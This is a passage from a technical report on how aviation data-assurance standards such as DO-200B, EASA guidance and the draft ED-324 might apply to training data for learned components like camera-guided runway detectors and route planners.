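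| No equivalent | Independence of the training, validation and test sets |
| No equivalent | Necessary changes to the data, such as making people anonymous |

Seven objectives for data management then cover the steps from collection to training. The developer must find sources that match the operational design domain (ODD), ensure the labels meet the requirements, and define how to prepare the data. If a contractor labels the data, the developer sets the quality the contractor must achieve. Further objectives cover cleaning the data, converting them into more useful forms if the learning method requires it, and dividing them into the three sets. The developer must verify the data throughout, much as a terrain supplier verifies the output of each processing phase.

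EASA also lists errors that the developer should look for. The cameras that collect the data may differ from those on the aircraft in service, or all the data may come from one source. People or tools may remove an image as an outlier when it shows a rare but real condition, and labellers make mistakes. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data point with the training and validation sets, and ideally it should be real data supplemented with synthetic data. Each operation on the data should be reproducible, so that someone can trace an example to its source.

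A developer can follow a procedure much like a terrain supplier's and still change the data in ways the supplier could not. EASA accepts filling in a missing value with the average for the whole dataset, or capping an extreme value. Doing either to data on a mountain range would remove the peaks an aircraft most needs to avoid. In training, an occasional invented value may do no harm, because the model learns from the dataset as a whole.

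EASA does not yet accept models that keep learning in service, so the dataset behind an approved model is fixed. A developer can give it a version number, store it and audit it like an edition of a terrain file.

EASA cites ED-76A in an "anticipated means of compliance", its term for a suggested way to meet an objective. The objective lists the required data qualities without mentioning the standard. EASA expects to refine the means of compliance as industry standards progress, including the one from the joint SAE and EUROCAE group, so it could later drop the reference to ED-76A and keep all the requirements.

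The 2024 paper was meant as groundwork for formal rules. On 10 November 2025 EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. When EASA summarised its approach for Asia-Pacific regulators in September, it included controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the data's quality and representativeness, but it did not name ED-76A or any other data standard.

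EASA classes an aircraft that flies without a pilot's supervision as Level 3, or advanced automation, the level above assistance and teamwork. The 2024 paper does not cover Level 3, but Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June and open for comments until 12 August, does (EASA, 2026). The new issue also adds reinforcement learning, which could train a route planner, for example. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to earn a higher score.

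Reinforcement learning is a harder case for a data standard. Much of the training data does not exist until training begins, because the model's own actions produce it, and there are no labels to check. A developer could still apply DO-200B's methods to the terrain and weather files in the simulator. But what the model learns would also depend on the scoring rule, which is closer to a program than to a dataset.

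Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives but does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them. Supporters of a data standard can fairly say that DO-200B was written to fill this kind of gap, since it describes how suppliers should organise the work once someone has set the requirements.

European research practice is moving in a similar direction. In May, JARVIS (2026), a project that developed digital assistants for aircraft, air traffic control and airports, published a white paper on dataset creation. It covers everything from acquisition and storage to long-term maintenance. It recommends traceability and version control, which any supplier of terrain data would recognise, as well as representativeness and bias monitoring. The paper offers lessons from a research project, so it shows what developers have found useful but carries no regulatory weight.

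### Graded data outside aeronautical databases

Grading many kinds of data by risk also has a precedent. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network in the UK, formed a working group on data because most industries' safety standards dealt with hardware and software and barely considered data separately. The group's first draft, *Data Safety* (2014), named DO-200A, the predecessor of DO-200B, as one of the few standards with specific guidance on data integrity. It proposed "data integrity levels" for use in any industry and noted that aviation's data process assurance levels (DPALs) were a related idea.

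SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2016) opens with a case that shows why data assurance should cover more than navigation databases. In May 2014, a Qantas Boeing 737 felt nose-heavy on take-off from Perth and exceeded its calculated take-off safety speed by about 25 knots, though the flight ended safely. Investigators traced the imbalance mainly to incorrect passenger data, which is not aeronautical data but still affected how the aircraft flew.

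The 2016 edition lists 23 types of safety-related data, from maintenance records to training manuals. One is verification data, the real or synthetic values that engineers use to test a system. A test set for a runway detector fits this description, although the working group was not writing about machine learning. The group later addressed machine learning in SCSC (2025), which includes an appendix on training data with entries on coverage, diversity and the assurance of datasets.

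The current edition of SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) requires anyone claiming conformance to set and justify "data safety assurance levels". Each level indicates how rigorously engineers should demonstrate the relevant properties of the data, and the rigour must match the data's contribution to the system's risk. Engineers can assign a level to a single item or to a collection, so a set of 100,000 images could have one level. The guidance lists 24 properties to consider, while DO-200B has seven data quality requirements. Some of the 24 are not on aviation's list, such as fidelity, which is how well the data match the real thing. SCSC also defines "integrity" more broadly than aviation does. It requires data to be correct and true as well as unaltered, so a wrong label would be an integrity failure even if nobody had changed it since the labeller drew it.

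This makes the guidance a better fit for images than DO-200B, but it has less authority. SCSC offers it as a supplement to existing standards, and any specific data objectives in those standards normally take precedence. The working group lists further guidance on machine learning among its future tasks.

### Why the levels are harder to borrow

Extensions of the data standard have so far borrowed its list of qualities but left out most of its grading. Picard and colleagues expect developers of a critical system to comply with all of their recommendations, and they offer no lighter set for systems that could do less harm. They do not base the 10 percent tolerance for sun elevation on how much harm a misread signal could do. EASA turned DO-200B's three numbered assurance levels into a general requirement for integrity. It does expect stricter data requirements for more critical applications,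 but it ties them to the assurance level of the machine learning constituent. Its example is the independence of the datasets. The training and test sets might share some images in a low-criticality application, but could share none in a more critical one.

Part of the grading would transfer easily, since a cyclic redundancy check protects an image file as well as a terrain tile. The qualities that DO-200B lacks are harder to grade. For example, a cyclic redundancy check cannot detect that a dataset has too few images of wet runways.

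Supporters of the extension can reasonably answer that, since DPALs grade effort, a standard could grade the effort that goes into labels and sampling in the same way. Critical datasets might need two people to label each image independently, while routine ones need only one. The tolerance for sun elevation might shrink from 10 percent to 2 percent. Choosing such figures would still require a judgement that terrain suppliers don't have to make, because nobody knows how much a shortage of low-sun images weakens a detector until they have trained and tested it.

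## What the levels would require of a dataset for camera-guided landing

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft the size of an airliner lands by camera, using a learned model to find the runway's corners. Earlier in the flight, a learned planner picks a route that clears the terrain. To keep the example simple, the aircraft has no other source of position for landing and no separate terrain warning system. An error in either function could then cause a crash that kills several people on the ground, so both failures are catastrophic.

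No official assurance levels exist for the training data of a camera-guided landing system. The levels below come from applying DO-200B as if every item were aeronautical data, and a manufacturer's safety assessment might well assign different ones. Each level is based on the worst plausible effect of a fault that alters many values at once, as processing faults usually do.

| Data | Effect of a wrong value | DPAL | Checks required | Can they be done? |
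|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed runway corners | Moves the label in every image of that runway | 1 | Read-back of copied values; comparison with a second source | Yes |
| Camera calibration | Moves the label in every image from that camera | 1 | Repeat calibration; independent calculation | Yes |
| Aircraft position and attitude logs | Moves the labels from one flight or part of it | 1 | Error-detection codes; comparison with a second navigation system | Yes, if the aircraft carried one |
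| Training labels | Teaches the model a wrong position | 1 | Independent recalculation, or a second labeller | Yes, though the effect on the model stays unknown |
| Test labels | Lets a bad model pass or fails a good one | 1 | The same, by separate staff | Yes |
| Weather and light records | Overstates the conditions that the tests covered | 2 | Comparison with airport weather reports and the sun's calculated position | Partly |
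| Synthetic images | Teaches the model features that real runways lack | 1 | Error-detection codes; comparison with real images | Codes yes; the comparison has no agreed method |
| Terrain heights for training or scoring the planner | Rewards a route that hits a hill | 1 | Read-back; comparison with a second terrain source | Yes, for real terrain |

Weather and light records get the lower level because an error in one leaves the images and labels intact, but it still reduces the safety margin by hiding a gap in the tests.

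### From runway corners to labels

The LARD runway dataset shows how much a label depends on other data. For its first version, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) needed the latitude, longitude and altitude of each runway's four corners. They knew of no open database with these coordinates, so they relied on manual annotation, which is possible in a tool such as Google Earth.

A program then works out where each corner falls in each picture. It uses the camera's position and its pitch, roll and yaw to convert the corner's place on the Earth into distances from the camera, which are X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres ahead. It then converts these into pixels:

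u = u₀ + f · X/Z

v = v₀ + f · Y/Z

where u and v are the corner's column and row in the image, u₀ and v₀ mark the image centre, and f is the focal length in pixels. For an image W pixels wide with an angle of view α,

f = W / (2 tan(α/2))

A camera with 4,096 pixels across 60 degrees therefore has a focal length of about 3,547 pixels.

The labels for every image of a runway come from the same set of corner coordinates, so labeling takes very little work, but an error in one corner affects every image of that runway. The original training set has 14,433 images of only 32 runways, an average of about 451 each, so one mistyped corner would spoil about 3 percent of the training labels.

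For the same reason, checking the corners takes far less work than checking the labels. The 2026 version has around 110,000 images. At 20 seconds an image, one person would need about 600 hours to inspect them all, and a second, independent inspector would need another 600. The dataset covers about 980 runways in five image sources, or about 4,900 sets of corners. At two minutes a set, one person could check them all in about 160 hours.

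### How far an error moves the runway

If a survey puts a corner 1 metre too far to one side, X changes by 1 metre and the label moves by f/Z pixels. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the shift is 3,547 / 2,000, or about 1.8 pixels.

By contrast, a calibration error affects every image, whichever runway is in view. If the camera points 0.1 degrees away from the direction in its calibration record, every calculated direction is wrong by 0.1 degrees. At 3 kilometres, this displaces the runway's calculated position by 3,000 × tan 0.1°, or about 5 metres.

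| Distance to the runway | Label shift from a 1 m sideways survey error | Runway shift from a 0.1° calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 0.6 pixels | 10.5 m |
| 3 km | 1.2 pixels | 5.2 m |
| 2 km | 1.8 pixels | 3.5 m |
| 280 m | 12.7 pixels | 0.5 m |

The direction of a survey error also matters. On a 3-degree approach the camera sees the runway almost edge-on, so at 2 kilometres a 1-metre error along the runway shifts a corner's label by less than a tenth of a pixel. A 1-metre error in the corner's height shifts the label by 1.8 pixels, the same effect in the image as an error of about 19 metres along the runway.

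This would hardly affect the usual score for a detector, which often counts a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of their combined area. At 2 kilometres, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 80 pixels, and a sideways shift of 1.8 pixels still leaves an overlap of about 96 percent. The shift matters when software later calculates the aircraft's position from the corners.

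A calibration error can also go undetected in testing. If it puts every training label 6 pixels to the left of the runway, the model learns to predict positions 6 pixels too far left, and it scores well on a test set labelled with the same calibration. On the aircraft that collected the images, the error cancels out because the onboard software uses the same wrong value to convert pixels back into angles. On another aircraft with a correctly calibrated camera, the model would place the runway 5 metres to the side of its true position at a distance of 3 kilometres. Testing with a second, separately calibrated camera would expose the error, but repeating the first test would not.

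### The grades that runway data already have

European states already grade the runway data they publish. The catalogue in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/938* (2022) sets an accuracy and an integrity class for many items, including these:

| Item | Accuracy | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the threshold, where the landing area begins | 1 m | Critical |
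| Position of the runway's end | 1 m | Critical |
| Elevation of points on the centreline | 0.25 m | Critical |
| Runway width | 1 m | Essential |
| Runway bearing | 0.01° | Routine |
| Outline of the runway | None set | None |
| Position of painted markings | None set | None |

The camera sees the runway's outline and markings, which have no grade. A developer would have to calculate the corners from the other items, for example by starting at the threshold, moving half the runway's width to either side, and following the bearing to the far end. This calculation mixes data from all three classes. Altering the bearing by one degree would move the far corners of a 3,000-metre runway by 52 metres, although the bearing is classed as routine. The developer can avoid this by calculating the bearing from the positions of the two runway ends, which are both critical data. The width has no such substitute,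 so the developer would have to check it to the stricter level.

Even critical data may have errors larger than the accuracies in the table. The European catalogue follows the one in ICAO's *Aeronautical Information Management* (2018), which sets accuracy requirements for runway data at 95 percent confidence, so about 49 of 980 thresholds that meet the requirement could still be off by more than a metre. With an average of 112 images per runway, that would affect about 5,500 labels.

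Copying from the wrong document is riskier still. Under the European catalogue, states publish threshold positions to a hundredth of an arc-second, about 30 centimetres, but charts may round them to a whole arc-second. A developer who took the latitude of an east-west runway from a chart could be up to 15 metres out, which is 27 pixels at 2 kilometres. A read-back would not catch the error, because the copied value would match the chart.

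### When the official survey is the wrong source

For photographs taken from a real aircraft, the official survey is probably the best source of corners. It would also need no further validation under DO-200B, because it is an authoritative source.

The official survey can be the wrong source for synthetic images, because a label has to match the runway in the picture. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates do not always fall on the same spot in different image tools. Satellite photographs are not perfectly aligned with the virtual Earth, providers use different ground heights, and flight simulators simplify shapes. A threshold position that is correct to the centimetre at the real Toulouse airport could miss the threshold by several metres in a rendering of it and still satisfy the rule on authoritative sources.

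That is why the group recalculated the corners for each image source. People labeled the threshold markings in 500 overhead pictures, and the group trained a detector to find them in the rest. Under DO-200B this detector would be a data-processing tool, so the developer would have to qualify it or check its output. Qualifying it would mean assuring a learned model, which is the problem the dataset is meant to help solve. Having people check the 4,900 sets of corners would be easier.

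Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) are more confident about calculated labels, writing in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that automatic projection "directly satisfies the requirement for label accuracy". The projection is exact, but the labels are only as accurate as the corners, camera position and calibration used to calculate them. Errors in where the imagery is placed on the Earth largely cancel if annotators mark corners on Google's imagery and Google's tool also renders the pictures, but not if the pictures come from another source.

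### Calibration values held in the aircraft

The aircraft also needs calibration values, such as its camera's mounting angles and lens distortion, to convert the model's pixel coordinates into angles. The FAA circular on DO-200B excludes these values as parameter data, along with configuration files and other lookup tables that adapt equipment to a particular aircraft. If an error in the calibration values could cause a catastrophic failure, the software rules would require the manufacturer to verify them to design assurance level A.

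The same mounting angle may also be stored on the developer's computer, where it determines the position of every label from that camera. Neither the circular nor the software rules cover this copy, because it is not carried on the aircraft. A technician might recalibrate the camera, correct the value in the aircraft and follow every software rule, while the training labels were still computed from the old value. Applying DO-200B literally would at least require a record of which calibration produced which labels, so that someone could find and recalculate the affected labels.

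### Errors in the aircraft's position and attitude

For images from real flights, the developer needs to know where the aircraft was and which way it pointed when each image was taken. An attitude error moves the label just as a calibration error does, but it can vary from one image to the next. Suppose the aircraft is turning at 3 degrees a second and the camera's clock is a tenth of a second behind the navigation system's. The recorded heading is then wrong by 0.3 degrees, which shifts the label by 19 pixels, or 16 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres. When the aircraft flies straight and steady, the same clock error barely moves the label, so a check of a few calm approaches would miss it.

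Synthetic images avoid errors from unsynchronised clocks, but their camera angles can still be wrong. Bougacha and colleagues point out that pitch, roll and yaw affect one another when software applies them in sequence. If the camera points 5 degrees down and rolls by 10 degrees, applying the two rotations in the wrong order turns the view sideways by about 0.9 degrees. At a distance of 3 kilometres, this shifts the view by 46 metres, the width of a runway.

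Independent redundancy, one of the checks that DASA lists for calculated data, suits this problem well because the geometry has only one right answer. Two programmers can each write the projection without sharing code, and if their results differ by more than a fraction of a pixel, at least one of them has made a mistake.

### Checking the labels themselves

Labels can also become wrong after a program has calculated them correctly. Google's tool prints a watermark on its pictures, and Ducoffe and colleagues expect users to remove it by cropping 300 pixels from the top and bottom. If a user crops the pictures but forgets to adjust the labels, every label is off by 300 pixels. A terrain supplier would recognise this as an ordinary conversion fault, and the usual checks would find it.

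One of them is a reversibility check, in which a program projects the labelled corners back onto the ground and compares them with the original coordinates. The comparison has to allow for rounding, because with the 4,096-pixel camera at 2 kilometres, rounding a label to the nearest pixel can shift the recovered corner by 0.3 metres sideways and 5 metres along the runway. The check cannot detect an error in the original coordinates, because projecting the label back gives the same wrong position.

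Hand-drawn labels need a different approach. The original dataset includes 103 real images that the group took from landing videos and labelled by clicking on the corners. The videos came without camera details or the aircraft's position, so nobody can recalculate these labels. According to DASA, validation is the most suitable check for data that a user enters, since there is no earlier version to compare it with. Here, a second person would have to label the images independently, which is easy for 103 of them. But both people would be guessing where part of the cockpit hides a corner, which Cappi and colleagues say can happen in real images.

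Test labels need as much care as training labels, even though the model never learns from them, because people rely on them to notice when the model is bad. Even the rule for which runways the test counts can change the result. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on runways for which the aircraft was inside the specified approach cone. On a standard scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.97 when the test counted only such runways, but 0.91 when the test also counted runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the cone.

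The joint SAE and EUROCAE group seems to take a similar view of test data. According to Cappi and colleagues, the group expects developers who follow its forthcoming standard to demonstrate the quality of their datasets, or at least of the test set for low-criticality applications. A developer who can apply level 1 checks to only one of the sets should probably choose the test set.

### Weather, light and synthetic scenes

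A developer can check light records against the time and place of each image, and weather records against airport weather reports. But those reports describe conditions at the airport and may not include a patch of mist 4 kilometres away on the approach, which is why the table entry is "partly".

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, by Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), describes a system that identifies vehicles from a surveillance aircraft and whose failure would have only minor effects on the aircraft. Some of the image records lacked details of light or weather. The group lowered the dataset's score but accepted the gap because of the system's low criticality. In tests, the model did worse when there was noise or the surroundings varied. A developer of an automatic landing system could not accept such gaps so easily,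 because they would leave it unclear which conditions the tests had covered.

The time recorded for a synthetic image may not match the lighting in it. A LARD scenario file gives a date and time for each picture, but a satellite photograph already contains the shadows from when it was taken. A scenario set for early morning may therefore show midday shadows, and a program that calculates the sun's elevation from the recorded time would still count the picture as a low-sun example.

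An error-detection code can protect a synthetic image, but full traceability is probably unachievable because Google does not disclose how it combines and adapts its satellite images. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that this processing may also introduce biases. Showing that the images resemble what a real camera would see is even harder. Cappi and colleagues make this resemblance a data quality requirement, but leave the evidence for accepting synthetic images to future work.

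When Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane, it did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from the four other sources. A detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. A model can evidently learn the look of one image tool, and training on a mixture of tools reduces the problem. Tests on these five sources cannot show whether the reduction is enough for a real camera over a real runway.

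### Terrain heights for a learned planner

A learned planner can depend on terrain heights in training, testing and flight. In training, a simulator uses them to check whether a practice route hits the ground. In testing, a scoring program uses them to evaluate the finished planner. In flight, the planner takes them as input, and these heights are aeronautical data that DO-200B already covers. The definition of aeronautical data may also cover the heights used in the simulator, since the FAA lists flight simulators among the applications of such data, although it presumably meant those that train pilots.

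If the simulator's terrain file shows a summit 1,000 metres too low and the scoring program uses the same file, the planner can fly through the mountain and still pass. A scoring program with a correct file would expose the fault, provided that the test includes a route near that summit. The most useful check is therefore to take the scoring heights from a different survey. This takes little effort, and is more than DO-200B would require if the terrain data came from an authoritative source.

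Two correct files can also disagree because they describe different surfaces. ICAO distinguishes the bare earth from the canopy, which includes the height of the vegetation, and requires every terrain dataset to state which surface it records. Suppose a planner is trained on canopy heights to clear the recorded surface by a fixed margin. If it then flies with bare-earth data, in which forested hills are about 20 metres lower, it would lose that much clearance over the trees.

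The required accuracy also changes along the route. ICAO requires terrain data to be accurate to 3 metres within 10 kilometres of the airport's reference point. Beyond that, out to 45 kilometres or the edge of the airport's control area, whichever is closer, it requires the same accuracy only for ground that rises more than 120 metres above the lowest runway. For lower ground, 30 metres is enough. This suits aircraft on published routes, which pass well above the low ground, but an uncrewed aircraft looking for somewhere to make a forced landing might be heading for that ground.

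Developers might also train a planner on invented mountains, to give it more variety than the real world offers. Requirements for accuracy and traceability to a survey don't apply to the heights in such a file, because there are no real mountains to compare them with. The file still needs protection against accidental changes, and someone has to judge whether the invented terrain is realistic enough.

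### One level for the whole training set

Under the FAA's rule for mixed data, the strictest level applies to all data that the developer does not keep separate. In this example, the developer can separate only some of the data. The planner's terrain heights can stay in their own files because the runway model never uses them. The weather and light records can keep DPAL 2 as long as they only describe the images. If a developer uses those records to pick extra low-sun images for training, the records help shape the model and need DPAL 1 like the rest.

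The corners, calibration values and logs cannot be separated in this way, because every calculated label depends on all three. A terrain supplier can separate a few dangerous valleys from the rest of a continent, because an altered height in one valley has no effect on another. A developer cannot easily divide the images by airport, because training adjusts the same parameters with every image. Wrong labels from an airport where the aircraft will never land can still affect how it lands at Toulouse, so the strictest level applies to all 110,000 images unless someone can show that this effect is harmless.

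## The case for grading the learned component instead of its data

A wrong runway label can cause harm only if a landing system steers by the output of a model that learned from it. The joint SAE and EUROCAE group therefore wants engineers to grade the learned component that performs the function, using the safety assessment they already carry out. The component's level then determines how carefully the developer must handle the training data.

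DO-200B also works back from a function to its data, but it can do this for each value separately, whereas training combines the effects of all the labels. On the component view, the trained component is the first place where anyone can name a failure and judge its effect.

The function also stays the same when the technology changes. ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, takes its advice from precalculated data that are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. Werner and colleagues describe attempts to compress these data into neural networks. A wrong instruction to climb would be equally dangerous from either version, so both would need the same assurance level.

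### What the existing standards could not handle

SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, formed the joint committee with EUROCAE in 2019. The committee began with a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which assessed whether current software, hardware and system standards suit machine learning. It concluded that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

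One problem they describe is test coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run. DO-178C requires more thorough coverage at level B than at level C, and more again at level A. But every input exercises all the neurons in a neural network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent. This removes much of the usual difference between testing at level C and testing at level A, and a standard that grades learned components has to replace it with something else.

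### The machine learning constituent

The draft standard, SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, applies its requirements to the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the FAA, treats the models and their data processing as "a single entity for assurance purposes". In a runway detector, the constituent might include the software that resizes the camera image, the network that finds the corners, and the code that turns its output into coordinates. A constituent can span several pieces of hardware and software or form part of a single program.

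The training images are not part of the constituent, and come under the standard only through the process that produces it.

Engineers usually draw that process as a V. The left side runs down from the needs of the whole aircraft to individual parts, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger assemblies. The draft adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. The developer produces and checks a trained model in the first V, then builds it into the aircraft's hardware and software in the second. Applied to a runway detector, the steps that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe would look like this:

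| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Judges what a wrong runway position would do, which sets the constituent's level |
| Requirements | States how accurately the detector must place the corners, and in what conditions |
| Data management | Sets quality criteria, collects and prepares images, and divides them into training, validation and test sets |
| Model design | Builds, trains and tunes the model |
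| Verification | Checks the datasets, the data processing and the trained model against their requirements |
| Implementation | Moves the model to the aircraft's computer and confirms that it performs as well there |

Data management comes after the requirements because it depends on them. Werner and colleagues explain that developers use the ranges in the operational design domain (ODD) to write data quality requirements and to check whether a dataset is complete and representative. A detector that will never work at night needs no night images, even at the strictest assurance level.

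The W also covers faults that no check of the data could find. For example, engineers might round off the model's parameters to fit a small onboard computer, and the detector might then miss distant runways even though every label was correct. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, tests of separate items cannot show whether the installed model still matches the trained one, so engineers have to check the match after integration. The FAA would like more emphasis on evaluating the finished model and less on the development process, but it agrees that existing guidance leaves a gap.

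### How the duties change with the level

Under the draft, the objectives a developer must meet and the evidence they must produce depend on how a failure would affect safety. This also affects the data. For example, Cappi and colleagues reported lighter demands on low-criticality datasets.

EASA's 2024 concept paper applies the same idea to each objective. Depending on the assurance level, a developer must meet the objective, must meet it "with independence" between those who do the work and those who check it, or may choose whether to meet it.

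EASA also varies the objectives with the AI level, which describes how people and the system share authority. Some objectives apply only when people and the system work as a team. EASA treats the AI level as largely separate from criticality, since a system that only assists a pilot can still be critical to safety. DO-200B has no equivalent of the AI level.

In September, EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators that the effort should also reflect how much people rely on an AI system. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the rigour required depends on the risk. For the detector that located painted markings for the LARD labels, the risk would depend on the component that learns from those labels.

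### A draft that stops at level C

The draft first issue of the standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It applies only to supervised learning, to models that stop learning before they enter service, and to components up to design assurance level (DAL) C. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE present this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for the two higher levels.

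The second issue of the standard should cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. Until then, a route planner that learned by trial and error in a simulator is outside the standard at every level, while one that learned from labelled examples of good routes could qualify.

Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August. The group was then aiming for June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In late October the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so it was probably still a draft in early December. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

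It is unclear whether the draft cites DO-200B or ED-76A. Bezzecchi and colleagues name the system, software and hardware standards that the draft connects to, and they mention neither data standard. But they only outline the draft, so its guidance on data management could still cite one of them.

The delay matters to EASA because it wants the standard in time to support its own AI rules, which are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March and that the comments were still unanswered in September.

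### What regulators accept

In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially refuse any learned constituent containing level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled examples, it would accept only level D. It cited a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

One of these objectives is to put a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. A developer could apply the strictest DO-200B checks to every image and still be unable to calculate that limit. Better data handling alone would therefore not persuade EASA to raise the ceiling.

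Designers of conventional systems can often give a part a lower assurance level than its function if an independent part would catch its errors. EASA's paper allows no such reduction for items inside a learned constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a learned part's level can't be lowered simply because the part belongs to a larger system.

EASA's short June announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions no change to the ceiling, although the new issue covers aircraft operating without human supervision. These aircraft are likely to have more functions whose failure would be catastrophic, because nobody on board can step in. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the new issue's opening chapters, describes one possible exception. The required level could drop by one step for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for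 the most catastrophic failures.

Few approvals have tested these limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether any followed. EASA's September account of its recent work lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

The FAA has gone further with one level D function, Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots, who can ignore it. The function uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins described the network, its ODD, and how the data was collected and the model trained, and gave the FAA test results. The two then agreed on a way to show compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle new certification questions. The agreement approves a method,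 and Collins would still need approval for a product that uses it.

### Consequences for the data levels

No standard links the level of a learned component to a level for its training data. The closest available match comes from DASA's table for flight-planning software, which pairs both scales with the same failure categories:

| Component's DAL | Matching data process assurance level (DPAL) | Position of learned components |
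|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Outside the draft standard; EASA initially refuses them |
| B | 1 | Outside the draft standard; EASA initially refuses them |
| C | 2 | Within the draft; EASA will consider supervised learning |
| D | 2, or perhaps the new 2B | Within the draft; the FAA has agreed on a method for one function |

If training data took their level from the component, DPAL 1 would currently have no approved use in learned components. The uncrewed cargo aircraft that lands by camera would have no route to approval, because its detector and planner both need level A. Nearly all of their training data were graded DPAL 1, but meeting that level would not make either component acceptable.

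Designers could add a second source of position and a separate terrain warning system. If a detector error then caused only a major failure, the detector might need level C and its data DPAL 2. The daily work would change less than one might expect from the lower levels, because critical and essential data need the same kinds of checks.

Some data would stay at DPAL 1 because of their other uses. A surveyed runway threshold is critical data in Europe whether or not anyone trains a model with it. The two scales could also stop matching if EASA adopts the exception for systems that make flying safer. A component whose failure would be hazardous might then drop from level B to level C, but its data would still need DPAL 1 under DO-200B's logic because the failure would be just as severe.

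### The objection that one component mixes unlike data

A single level for the component does not help a developer decide which data to check most carefully. In the landing example, labels, calibration values and weather records would all get the component's level, although errors in them have very different effects. A developer could spend most of the checking time on individual labels when checking the runway corners might prevent more errors.

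Someone who prefers to grade the component can answer that the developer doesn't have to work this way. In the data quality requirements for a level C detector, the developer could set tight limits for calibration and looser ones for weather records. But the developer would then be sorting data by the effect of an error, much as DO-200B does, without agreed classes.

Datasets also outlast the components that first use them. A company might train a level D display on a set of runway images and later use the same images for level C landing guidance. Each component would have a level, but the dataset would carry no record of how carefully its makers had checked it. Like the publishers that use ICAO's classes, companies that sell training images cannot foresee every use. If the images carried a DPAL, the next buyer would know how rigorously the seller had processed them, but would still have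 to find out whether they covered the new component's ODD.

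## The case for judging the trained model and guarding it in flight

Assurance levels for datasets and for components both describe how carefully people worked. A developer could meet every objective for a level C runway detector and still produce one that fails to detect wet runways, because no procedure guarantees what a network will learn. Some engineers and regulators would therefore put more weight on testing the finished model and on safeguards around it in flight. Durand and colleagues argue for this in their black-box approach, and the FAA leans the same way.

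### What the FAA wants to know about a trained model

The FAA, which objects to the draft joint standard's emphasis on process, has described six characteristics of a trained model in its meetings with industry, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It expects applicants to use these characteristics to set requirements for each system, and then to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

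| Characteristic | The FAA's meaning | Example question for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | How far are the predicted corners from the labelled ones? |
| Behaviour | The output inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the unintended output outside it | What does it report when no runway is in view? |
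| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | How large will the error be at a new airport? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How likely is the true corner to be within 2 pixels? |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when the input changes slightly | Does a little haze move the corners? |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid inputs | Do the images include every distance and angle in the ODD? |

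The last row shows that the FAA intends to consider the data. Precision also depends on the data, because engineers measure it against labels, and a detector that reproduced wrong labels exactly would get a perfect score. But the list leaves out how the developer processed the data, which is the main concern of DO-200B.

The FAA gives its reasons in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Because engineers cannot trace a network's weights back to requirements, the agency would evaluate the trained model as a mathematical function, then use traditional methods for the software and hardware that run it. It also suggests stress-testing the learned part by itself, then testing it further in the system and the aircraft, because engineers may be unable to list all the ways it could fail.

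The FAA and NASA are exploring a more flexible way to argue that a system is safe, called Overarching Properties. An applicant must show that the system's definition captures what people want from it (intent), that the system does what the definition says (correctness), and that anything else it does is acceptably harmless (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the method to a learned function at the highest design assurance level (DAL), which the draft joint standard does not cover. It is an unapproved worked example, and the argument still has to cover training.

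### The cruise-level adviser

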